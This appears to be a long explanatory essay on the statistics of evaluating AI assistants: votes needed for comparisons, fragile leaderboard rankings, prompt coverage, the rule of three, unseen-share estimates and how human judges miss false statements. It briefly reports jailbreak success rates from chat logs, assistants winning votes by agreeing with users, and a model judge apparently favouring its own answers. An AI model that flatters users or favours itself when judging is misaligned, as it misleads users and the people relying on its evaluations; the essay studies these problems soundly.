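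Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median margin was 0.32 on Chatbot Arena and 0.29 on MT-Bench, so about 30 votes would be enough. This fits poorly with the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgements than people usually collect. But two versions of the same assistant probably have much in common, so a developer comparing them is more likely to face a close contest than someone comparing models chosen at random.

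On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs written by models, Lee reports that 27 of 66 pairs of models had margins within 0.10. That analysis includes pairs with as few as ten votes, for which the standard error of the margin is about 0.16, so sampling error may have put some pairs on the wrong side of the 0.10 cutoff.

Leaderboards combine many such contests into one ranking. Chatbot Arena does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each assistant a score θ and sets the probability that assistant i beats assistant j at

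1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different assistant first. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them, and recalculated the scores exactly to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two assistants, both preview versions of GPT-4.

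In both votes, one of these leading models lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Such results are very unlikely under the fitted scores, so each one moves the scores more than an ordinary result would. When Huang and colleagues gave the two cases to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would have voted differently. The voters may have clicked the wrong button or wanted something unusual. In other cases, a strong model may lose to a weak one because it gave a bad answer. The ranking treats these losses the same as mistaken votes, but they are worth reading for anyone interested in consistency.

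The two-vote result describes the worst case. Removing 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, about 575 votes, left the same assistant first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards tested, the top assistant stayed first in every trial. Chatbot Arena's top ranking was fragile because the two leading models were nearly tied, so their order was weak evidence that one was better. Accounting for sampling error does not remove the problem. Even when a ranking separated models only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

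In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, warns against assuming that a top model will consistently outperform the others if its rank depends on two or three votes. She is right, but we shouldn't assume this of a model whose first place is secure either. Nardo's abusive chatbot, for example, would still have a 54% win rate after a hundred thousand votes.

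### Whether better prompts or different sampling would help

MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust than Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that its carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. But MT-Bench compares only six models, so wider gaps between them could explain the result even if the votes are no better.

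Lee's more specific explanation is that carefully chosen questions reduce the variation in preferences from prompt to prompt. For model pairs that appeared on both platforms, the paper reports a median variance between prompts of 0.102 on Chatbot Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and a variance within prompts of 0.000 and 0.015, respectively. If this explanation were right, developers could learn more from each vote by choosing prompts carefully, and users would be seeing a real difference in consistency between the two kinds of prompt.

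But the comparison can't show this, because Chatbot Arena has almost no repeated prompts. According to Lee's appendix, more than 99.9% of prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models. With one vote, the measured win rate on a prompt is either 0 or 1, so the measured variance within the prompt is always zero, and all the randomness of individual votes appears as variation between prompts. The Chatbot Arena figure is p(1 − p), the variance of the votes. As with assistants C and D, it would be the same whether preferences depended heavily on the prompt or not at all.

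MT-Bench's figure is lower partly because its prompts have several votes each. Its 3,355 votes, spread over 80 questions and 15 pairs of models, come to about 2.8 votes per question and pair. Averaging these votes removes some of the randomness. Suppose the true win rate varied equally from prompt to prompt on both platforms, with a variance of 0.046, and the randomness of a single vote added another 0.056. Then one vote per prompt would give

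0.046 + 0.056 = 0.102,

while 2.8 votes per prompt would give

0.046 + 0.056/2.8 = 0.066.

These match the two figures Lee reports. Lee's figures are medians over several pairs, so the exact match has no special significance, but it shows that the number of votes per prompt could account for the whole difference. Curated prompts may still produce steadier preferences, but testing that would require several votes per prompt on both platforms.

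The margins don't clearly support the explanation either. Lee argues that MT-Bench produces larger margins, but its median and 10th-percentile margins are both smaller than Chatbot Arena's. Another comparison in the paper, using equal numbers of votes, does favour MT-Bench, but it seems to include many more Chatbot Arena pairs, so the difference could come from the models being compared.

Lee proves that a developer with a fixed number of votes cannot do much better in the worst case by concentrating them on certain types of prompt than by sampling every type in proportion to its frequency. Suppose each type i has a share wᵢ of the population and receives Nᵢ votes. In the worst case, the models differ only on the type with the smallest Nᵢ/wᵢ, which is the type the evaluator has sampled least relative to its frequency. Proportional sampling makes this ratio the same for every type, so none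 is neglected.

When every type of prompt is about equally informative, moving votes from one type to another gains nothing. Lee simulated a two-stage plan that assigns a few votes to every type and the rest to the types with the largest apparent margins. The plan helped when a few types accounted for most of the difference, but when the types were about equally informative, it did worse than proportional sampling because it had wasted its first-stage votes.

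Lee also replayed the plan on existing data. It gave no improvement on average on Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as languages. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two models are equal, so neither plan was detecting much.

The final test in the two-stage plan uses only votes on the selected prompt types, so a significant result can show that the models differ on those types but not that one would win across the whole population of prompts. Proportional sampling suits an estimate of the average but reveals little about rare types, because a type that makes up 1% of prompts gets only about three votes out of 300.

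The theory also needs a qualification for cases where each model is better on different prompts. Lee measures the available signal by the squares of the margins on individual prompts, so an advantage for either model adds to it. Suppose B wins 75% of the time on half the prompts and 25% of the time on the other half. By this measure, the models should be easy to tell apart with enough votes. But with one vote on each independently drawn prompt, the votes are indistinguishable from coin tosses. The proof avoids this problem by using a test that requires knowing the margin for each prompt in advance. A real evaluator would see a 50% win rate and might well conclude that the models were interchangeable, even though a user who mostly sends one kind of prompt would strongly prefer one of them.

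### When fewer than 100 examples are enough

Small test sets work well when the gap between models is large and the prompts are all of one kind. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) asked professional proofreaders to rank summaries by FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4 of 100 news articles from each of three collections. To test whether fewer articles would have been enough, they drew 1,000 smaller sets from each 100 and checked whether the preferred model changed. They report that sets of 50 always produced the same winner as the full 100, while sets of 25 occasionally reversed it.

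This roughly matches the formula's prediction. Three models and three collections give nine comparisons, and in seven of them the winner took between 68% and 90% of the votes. A typical win rate of 79% needs only about 31 votes to confirm, so paying for thousands would have wasted money.

The other two comparisons were closer. StableLM beat FlanT5 by 54% to 46% on one collection, and a margin that small takes about 1,640 votes to detect reliably. That lead seems unlikely to have survived in all 1,000 random sets of 50 articles, since ordinary sampling variation should have reversed it in at least a few. For every pair of models, drawing sets from the same 100 articles can show whether 50 articles give the same result as all 100, but not whether another 100 articles would.

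Shaib and colleagues found that what the judges were asked could matter more than the number of articles. When proofreaders ranked summaries from one collection by general preference, StableLM won only 21% of its comparisons with GPT-4. When they judged the same summaries on how well they captured the main details, StableLM won well over half. Its narrow lead over FlanT5 also became a narrow deficit when the judges imagined that they were monitoring the news for important world events. A developer who collected only general preferences would have had enough votes to choose GPT-4 confidently, but it would have been the wrong model for readers who mainly wanted the details.

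## Prompt coverage and the failures a test set never meets

A preference evaluation can only expose a failure that happens during the test. Suppose a share q of an assistant's responses fail, counted over all the messages users send. A developer draws n prompts independently from the prompt population and samples one response to each. Each response passes with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one fails is

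1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Failure rate q | Chance that 300 responses include a failure | Chance that a judge who notices half of all failures sees one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | 30,000 |

A developer who tests an assistant on 300 prompts will almost certainly see a failure that affects one response in a hundred, but will probably not see one that affects one in a thousand.

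The third column allows for judges who miss some failures. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability of noticing a failure. The probability that a response fails and the judge notices is then qs, so qs replaces q in the formula.

Seeing one failure may not be enough either. A developer could easily dismiss one or two failures as bad luck, and at a failure rate of 1%, 300 responses have only a 58% chance of including three or more.

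### What a clean result rules out

Suppose all 300 responses pass. If the true failure rate were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)^n. To find the rate at which a clean result becomes a 5% event, set

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

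For 300 prompts the bound is 1%, so a test that finds no failures is compatible with up to 26 million failures a day at ChatGPT's scale in mid-2025. If the judge notices only a share s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(ns), which is 2% for a judge who notices half of them and 5% for one who notices a fifth.

The bound applies only to the population the prompts came from. Meta's researchers wrote most of LIMA's 300 test prompts themselves, so even a perfect record on them would not have justified a 1% bound on the failure rate for ordinary users.

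### Rare kinds of prompt that add up

A long tail makes coverage worse than these figures suggest, because a developer usually wants to know which kinds of prompt go wrong as well as how often something does. Suppose 100 kinds of prompt each make up 0.3% of traffic. Together they account for 30% of use. A random set of 300 prompts misses any one of them with probability

0.997^300 ≈ 0.41.

On average, the set has no prompts from 41 of the 100 kinds, one prompt from 37, and two or more from 23 (figures are rounded). If the assistant fails on half the prompts of some kind, a single prompt of that kind has only a 50% chance of revealing the failure. The developer would need about 2,500 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of every kind.

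### Estimating the share of use that a test set has missed

In practice nobody hands the developer a list of kinds with their shares. But the prompts already drawn can show roughly how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

unseen share ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among the n prompts.

To see why this works, imagine setting aside one prompt at random and asking whether the others include any of its kind. They don't if its kind appears only once, and the chance of picking such a prompt is f₁/n. The prompt set aside is just like a new prompt from a user, so f₁/n also estimates the chance that the next user sends something of a kind not yet seen. *Forking* (2026) shows that if kind k has share pₖ, the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1, equals

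Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^n,

which is the expected unseen share after n draws. The 100 rare kinds above behave as they should: 37 of them appear once, giving 37/300, or 12%, and the 41 missing kinds at 0.3% each also come to 12%.

Suppose a developer sorts 300 prompts from usage logs into kinds and finds that 45 kinds appear only once. About 15% of traffic then consists of kinds missing from the test set. Those 45 prompts can also stand in for the missing kinds when estimating how often the assistant fails. If it fails on nine of the 45, it probably fails on around a fifth of the unseen 15%. The estimate doesn't identify which kinds those are.

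The unseen share is also subject to sampling error. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that after 300 independent draws, the true unseen share has at most a 5% chance of being ten or more percentage points above its expected value.

The estimated unseen share also depends heavily on how the developer groups the prompts. It is close to 100% if every distinct wording counts as its own kind, because nearly all 300 prompts then appear only once, and zero if the developer uses five broad topics. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to material drawn from language models and presents its results as upper bounds because paraphrases with the same meaning count as separate items.

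Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured a related effect in motion-sensor data. They sorted the readings into 14 activities, then split these by the sensor's tilt into 44 states, and then by intensity of movement into 78. The share of readings in thinly covered states grew with each split. In records of 275 hospital admissions grouped by detailed diagnosis code, 95% of admissions fell under codes with fewer than five cases. Pal and colleagues present their method as a Good–Turing framework, but they compute these figures from the shares observed in the sample. This treats every unseen state as having a share of zero, so the real gaps are probably a little larger.

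A sensible group contains prompts that the assistant handles about equally well. "Cooking" is too broad if the assistant gives good recipes but bad advice on food safety. Developers can't know in advance which groups are sensible, so it makes sense to calculate the unseen share under two or three ways of grouping the prompts and report all the results.

### What people send to chatbots

Three public collections of chatbot conversations show part of the prompt population. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they and the models wrote. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini,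 Grok and Perplexity had made public through share links.

| Collection | Period | Conversations | English | Average exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 78% | 2.0 |
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 | 53% | 2.5 |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | 62% | 4.6 |

Most WildChat conversations (59%) ended after one exchange, and 3.7% had more than ten. Conversation lengths in ShareChat are even more uneven. In the part that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzes, conversations with Gemini averaged 11.2 exchanges with a median of three, and those with Perplexity, a search-based assistant, averaged 1.6 with a median of one.

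These averages matter for any test that stops after one response. If conversations average 2.5 exchanges, only 40% of the assistant's responses answer an opening message. By this calculation, a test that uses only opening messages leaves out about 60% of the responses in WildChat and 78% of those in ShareChat. LIMA's weakness in conversation was in these later responses.

The collections also differ in languages and topics. After English, the most common languages in WildChat are Chinese (13%) and Russian (12%), while in ShareChat the second most common is Japanese (18%) and no other language reaches 3%. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, a classifier labeled 62% of the English opening messages as creative writing or help with writing and 7% as coding. Zheng and colleagues found that coding and software dominated the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the two projects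 overlapped in time and both offered free access. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, shows a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues found that 63% of messages to Perplexity sought information, compared with 34% of those to ChatGPT.

None of these collections is a random sample of what people ask. People who share a conversation choose one they are happy for others to see. WildChat required no account, and at least one of two automatic detectors flagged over 10% of its user messages as toxic. Zheng and colleagues noticed that two of their 20 topic clusters contained many near-copies of one template, which someone may have submitted by script. They warn that their topics might not reflect real use.

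Copies like these also undermine the Good–Turing estimate, which assumes independent draws. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of a later and larger version of WildChat, removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total, that came from only 3,099 internet addresses. It also excluded all data from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in traffic, much of which was not real conversation.

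Researchers then narrow the logs further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excludes non-English, adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable conversations from the original WildChat and draws 100,000 from the rest. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of how ordinary English conversations go wrong, but the language filter alone removed more than half of the collection, so the failure rates don't describe the whole of it.

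### Prompts that developers write or select

Developers who write their own prompts can test a particular requirement directly and, as with LIMA's prompts, keep them out of rivals' training data, but the set contains only what its writers thought of. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) describe such a test for ChatInvent, an assistant that chemists at AstraZeneca use. They wrote 20 questions to cover its expected functions and had a language model reword each one four times at different levels of formality. They then filled in details such as molecule names at random, which gave 100 questions.

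The researchers used the rewordings to test whether informal phrasing made the answers worse, and found no strong evidence that it did. For coverage, though, the set is closer to 20 questions than to 100. If a failure affects 5% of the underlying questions chemists might ask, 100 independently drawn questions would have a 99% chance of including at least one affected question, but 20 would have only a 64% chance.

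Pal and colleagues' framework includes a simple formula that shows what is at stake when the prompts are not a random sample. If the kinds of prompt missing from a test make up a share B of use, then

overall success rate = (1 − B) × success on covered kinds + B × success on missing kinds.

The test measures the assistant's success rate only on the kinds of prompts it includes. If the developers' prompts cover 85% of use and the assistant succeeds on 98% of them, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 83% to 98%, depending on the other 15%. A random sample of users' prompts removes this source of uncertainty, because each kind of prompt has a chance of appearing in proportion to its use.

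People who use a public test set usually rely on prompts that someone else selected. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these sets. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, of which more than 20 ask for recipes, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, and over 57% of them concern coding and debugging. An assistant that improved at debugging would therefore move far up on Arena-Hard and hardly at all on AlpacaEval. Neither set includes earlier messages from a conversation.

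Lin and colleagues built WildBench from 1,024 WildChat prompts, keeping the mix of task categories close to the original and including up to four earlier exchanges. But they removed prompts in other languages, toxic conversations, conversations with more than five exchanges, prompts under 10 tokens or over 3,000, near-duplicates, and tasks that three language models all rated as easy. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real conversations, the median user message has 13 tokens, so the length filter probably removes many ordinary requests. WildBench is good at ranking models, and its scores for top models had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard prompts. But it doesn't measure how often an assistant fails on easy questions or on questions in Russian.

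There is a real reason to select prompts this way. Suppose two models differ only on the hardest 20% of prompts, where B wins 70% of the time, and are evenly matched on the rest. Across all prompts, B wins

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54,

and by the formula in the previous section, detecting that margin takes about 1,640 votes. On the hard prompts alone it takes 66. Lee accordingly recommends curated prompts for ranking models on a limited budget, and broad, open-ended prompts when the aim is realism or coverage. The 66 votes are a bargain if the models really are equal on the other 80%, but a test restricted to hard prompts can't check that.

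### Drawing from logs, strata and reweighting

A simple random sample of the assistant's usage logs is the easiest way to estimate its overall failure rate. The formulas for detection and the rule of three then apply directly, provided the developer removes scripted traffic and doesn't let a few heavy users dominate. The developer also needs users' consent and must carefully remove personal details. The sample describes past use, and people may stop sending the kinds of request that an assistant has handled badly.

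A random draw still includes few rare prompts. To get more of them, the developer can divide the prompt population into strata (groups of similar prompts), draw a chosen number of prompts from each, and then weight the results by real use. If stratum h has a share Wₕ of the population, and the assistant fails on a share fₕ of the nₕ prompts drawn from it, the stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

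F = Σ Wₕfₕ, with variance of about Σ Wₕ²fₕ(1 − fₕ)/nₕ.

Suppose medical questions make up 2% of an assistant's traffic (all the numbers in this example are invented). The developer tests 100 medical prompts, of which 20 fail, and 200 others, of which four fail. The raw failure rate in the test set is 24/300, or 8%, which is far too high as an estimate for users because a third of the test is medical. The weighted estimate is

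0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.024.

A random draw of 300 prompts would have contained about six medical ones, and 30% of the time it would have shown no medical failure. With six medical prompts and one failure, the 95% interval for the medical failure rate would run from 3% to 56%. With 100 medical prompts, it runs from 13% to 29%, while the standard error of the overall failure rate rises only slightly, from about 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points.

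The estimate's accuracy depends on the weights. If medical questions make up 10% of use, the overall failure rate is 3.8%. The developer can also calculate a new total for different users without running the test again. For a health website where half the questions are medical, the same results imply a failure rate of 11%, assuming its users ask similar medical questions.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) applies the same idea to win rates. It trains a model on votes to predict how likely each assistant is to win on a given prompt, then averages these predictions over any chosen mix of prompts, such as one person's chat history or one company's requests. This removes the need for strata, but it depends on accurate predictions for rare prompts, which have few votes to learn from.

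Developers can also reweight an existing test set, though this makes the estimate less precise. Arena-Hard, for example, has about 285 coding prompts out of 500. If a developer expects coding to make up 7% of use, as in the WildChat sample, each of the other prompts has to count for much more than each coding prompt. If the results are about equally variable in both groups, the 500 prompts then give an estimate about as precise as 245 drawn at random. Reweighting can't make up for missing kinds of prompts, such as Russian prompts in a set that has none. It also can't make the remaining prompts typical of their category, and the people who built Arena-Hard chose its prompts for their ability to separate strong models.

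### How the mix of prompts changes results

The mix of prompts can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. Zheng and colleagues searched their logs for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into producing content it should refuse. They counted a jailbreak as successful when an automatic filter flagged the model's response, which happened in 109 of 7,304 conversations with GPT-4 (1.5%) and 53 of 29,971 with one version of Llama 2 (0.2%). They then built a safety test from 50 jailbreak conversations, choosing the top five attempts against each of ten models. On this test, GPT-4 failed 34% of the time and Llama 2 failed 16%. The lower rates describe use by the site's visitors in 2023 and the higher ones describe determined attackers, so a developer who quoted either without naming the mix of prompts would mislead people.

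Comparing failure rates from different services has the same problem. In the ShareChat study, an automated judge rated 88% of users' requests to Claude and 67% of those to Perplexity as completely satisfied. But the two services' users asked for different things, and the Claude figure comes from at most 946 conversations, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the assistants.

Model rankings also change with the mix of prompts. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), some models moved five places when the researchers reweighted the prompts in a standard benchmark, without adding any prompts or answers. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in Chatbot Arena data that adding votes, up to about a tenth of the total, on prompts in a model's best language could raise its rank by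 as many as 15 places.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks ten models separately for different categories of prompt and finds that the rankings differ. But even the baseline ranking has wide confidence intervals for most models, so some of the variation between categories is probably noise.

Repeating prompts in a test set can change a model's ranking even when the model itself stays the same. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 17 models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. It ranked itself first, which may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which it had done badly. By the time they had added 250 copies, it had dropped well down the ranking.

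Liu and colleagues propose a rating method that treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts to separate the models and two others choose models to win. Duplicate prompts don't affect the ratings, because they give the first player no new options. The method therefore protects a leaderboard from people who flood it with one kind of prompt. But it also discards the frequency of each kind, which a developer needs to estimate how often users will meet a failure. If a fifth of users ask for recipes, their prompts should get a fifth of the weight, even if they are repetitive.

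### Whether more prompts of the same kind help

One might object that larger test sets add little, because the hundredth recipe request tells the developer almost nothing that the first ten did not. For near-copies this is right, and it is possible to say how right. Suppose a test set contains m prompts of each kind, and let ρ be the correlation between results on two prompts of the same kind. For estimating an overall rate, n such prompts are worth only about

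n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. ChatInvent's 100 questions come in groups of five. If the results within a group always agree, ρ is 1 and the set is worth 20 questions. If ρ is 0.5, it is worth 33, and only if the results within a group are unrelated is it worth the full 100.

But prompts drawn at random from real use differ in kind. In the invented example with an unseen share of 15%, about one in seven of the next few prompts would be of a kind the set did not contain. A kind that makes up 0.3% of traffic has a 41% chance of being missed by a random set of 300 prompts, and a 5% chance of being missed by a set of 1,000.

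Adding more prompts of one kind is also worthwhile when a failure there would be serious. If an assistant answers ten questions about drug doses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such questions is 26%. After 300 answers without a failure, the bound is 1%. Those prompts need to differ as patients' questions do, with different drugs, ages and other conditions, since 300 rewordings of one question would mostly test that question.

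Enlarging a random sample does little to catch very rare kinds of prompts. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.01% of use, going from 300 prompts to 1,000 lowers the chance of missing it only from 97% to 90%. A developer worried about that kind of prompt will have to write some.

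## What judges notice and miss in a side-by-side comparison

When an assistant gives two users different storage times for cooked rice, a judge would have to compare both answers to see the contradiction. Judges in a preference evaluation read one prompt at a time, so even a careful judge can't take the assistant's answer to a different prompt into account.

In side-by-side comparisons, some inconsistent assistants look as good as consistent ones. For example, a question might have two common wordings and two possible answers that judges find equally convincing. Assistant E gives the same answer to both wordings, while Assistant F gives a different answer to each. Each of F's responses is as likely to win as E's, so the two have the same expected win rate, although users who compared their answers would soon stop trusting F.

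Careful judging helps somewhat when the question has a right answer. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a judge who knows the facts can vote against it. The developer then learns that the assistant gave a wrong answer, but not that it gives the right one to people who word the question differently. In other cases both answers are defensible. An assistant might give the same essay six out of ten for one teacher and eight for another, and a judge could reasonably approve both marks.

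A judge who read both wordings might notice the contradiction, but filtering out near-duplicate prompts, as Lin and colleagues did for WildBench, removes the pairs most likely to expose it.

A judge can still assess each response on its own and against the other. Experiments suggest that people readily notice a refusal but often miss a false statement.

### False statements that judges overlook

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared people's overall opinions of responses with the errors in them. The 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people, summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Workers saw two texts side by side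 but scored each one separately.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. A developer who relies on overall scores will therefore tend to favour an assistant that invents an answer over one that declines to answer.

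One likely reason is that checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal, because the judge has to look it up. Workers earned 30 pence for each pair they scored, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on a prompt and two texts.

First impressions also influenced the workers who checked for errors. To test their attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response below the one beside it over 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked these responses as false or self-contradictory more often than usual, although neither fault depends on the prompt. They seem to have decided a response was bad and then assumed it contained errors.

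In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowd workers looked for errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample. The table gives the share of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the responses | Crowd workers | Researchers |
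|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors 57% as often as the researchers did in cautious responses, 21% as often in ordinary ones and 9% as often in authoritative ones. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each tone, so the differences between tones in their own error rates could be chance. They also knew what they were looking for. Still, the workers missed most of the errors in ordinary responses, and an authoritative tone seems to have made them miss more.

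Such low detection rates make a clean test result much weaker evidence. If judges find no failures in 300 responses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% when they notice every false statement, about 5% when they notice 21% of them, and 11% when they notice 9%.

The way the researchers combined the labels probably explains part of the shortfall. Four workers checked each response, and the majority decided whether it contained an error, with a two-two split scored as half an error. Suppose each worker independently notices 30% of false statements. The majority vote would then register only about 22% of them, although 76% would be noticed by at least one worker. A developer who wants to find errors should therefore follow up on every response that any judge objects to, even though some objections will be mistaken.

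### Why agreeable answers win votes

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyzed real users' votes in about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations. GPT-4-Turbo labeled the responses for 29 properties, including friendliness, clarity and errors at three levels of severity. A regression estimated how likely a response was to win if it was better than its rival in one property and equal in the others. The researchers repeated the analysis with language models as judges.

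| Advantage over the rival | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 63% | 76% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49% | 50% |

Moderate errors hardly affected people's votes, and even severe errors had a surprisingly small effect. Suppose two assistants are equally good except that one makes a severe error on 10% of prompts. If voters behave as in the table, the faulty assistant will still win 48.7% of its comparisons, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 16,000 votes.

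Voters also disliked responses in which a model admitted its limits. They preferred responses that supported opinions expressed in the prompt, and cared little whether a response corrected the prompt's mistakes. An assistant can therefore gain votes by agreeing with users who disagree with each other.

The error figures need some caution because GPT-4-Turbo both labelled the errors and acted as a judge, so its apparent sensitivity to errors partly measures agreement with itself. Li and colleagues checked some of its labels and agreed with 85% of the errors it had found. When a label was wrong, voters were right to ignore the supposed error.

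The models in both studies are now obsolete. Newer assistants make fewer glaring errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for judges to spot, as with the two answers about HTTPS in Kim and colleagues' study that were rated highly but disagreed with each other. The preference for agreement persisted into at least 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that feedback from ChatGPT users sometimes favoured more agreeable responses.

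### When ratings and choices disagree

The result also depends on how the developer asks the question. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7. In a separate task, people compared the same responses in pairs and chose one or called them equal. If a person gives one response a 5 and another a 4, the ratings imply a preference for the first. In 500 comparisons, the preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice 59% of the time. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the two differed in 58% of about 42,000 comparisons.

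Outright reversals, where the ratings and the choice favoured opposite responses, occurred in only 14% of the human comparisons. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a preference.

Some of the mismatch between ratings and choices is ordinary disagreement between judges. If a tie in one and a preference in the other counts as half an agreement, ratings and choices agreed 63% of the time. By the same measure, one person's choices agreed with the majority choice of three other people 62.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a majority is steadier than one person's view, but it suggests that the change of method added little to the disagreement between judges.

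The evaluation method still affected which training approach looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings of single responses and another on choices between responses. They then had an assistant write 64 responses to each prompt and used each scoring model to pick the best one. When people evaluated the results by choosing between responses, the scoring model trained on choices was clearly better, raising the assistant's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the one trained on ratings. When people rated responses separately, there was practically no difference, with gains of 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

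It is less clear why ratings and pairwise choices diverge. According to the paper's abstract, people rated dense responses higher but preferred accurate ones when choosing between two. In an example the researchers discuss, people did the opposite, choosing the denser response in the pair but rating it lower.

### How many people should judge each response

Because judges disagree, a developer with a fixed budget must choose between paying more people to judge each response and testing more prompts. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied a version of this choice. They simulated ratings based on real data, in which many people had labelled items such as social media comments and chatbot conversations. The simulated labels were for single items, so the results apply only indirectly to side-by-side comparisons.

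In each simulation, model A's labels followed the same distribution as people's labels, while model B's followed that distribution with random noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show A to be better. They used several measures, including accuracy, which is how often a model's most common label for an item matches people's most common label. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of labels, so it distinguishes a comment that 55% of people call toxic from one that 95% call toxic.

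| Data | Ratings needed for accuracy | Ratings needed for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500, with 1 per item | 1,000, with 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000, with 1 per item | 500, with 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500, with 2 per item | 1,000, with 140 per item |

More items usually helped when the researchers scored accuracy. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, A beat B in 86% of runs with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but in only 23% with 250 ratings on each of ten items. The main exception was a set of tweets with 12 possible labels, where many ratings per tweet also improved accuracy. More raters per item helped when the aim was to reproduce the spread of opinion. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a summary for general readers, Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per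 item are often too few and that capturing disagreement often takes more than ten.

That advice would be risky for someone testing consistency across prompts. The cheapest designs in the table's last column use only six to eight items, which works because the simulation makes B worse on every item, so almost any handful will show the difference. A real assistant may fail on one kind of prompt and do well on others, and eight prompts would probably include none of the kind it fails on. Adding judges also gives no information about the other responses the assistant could have written to the same prompt.

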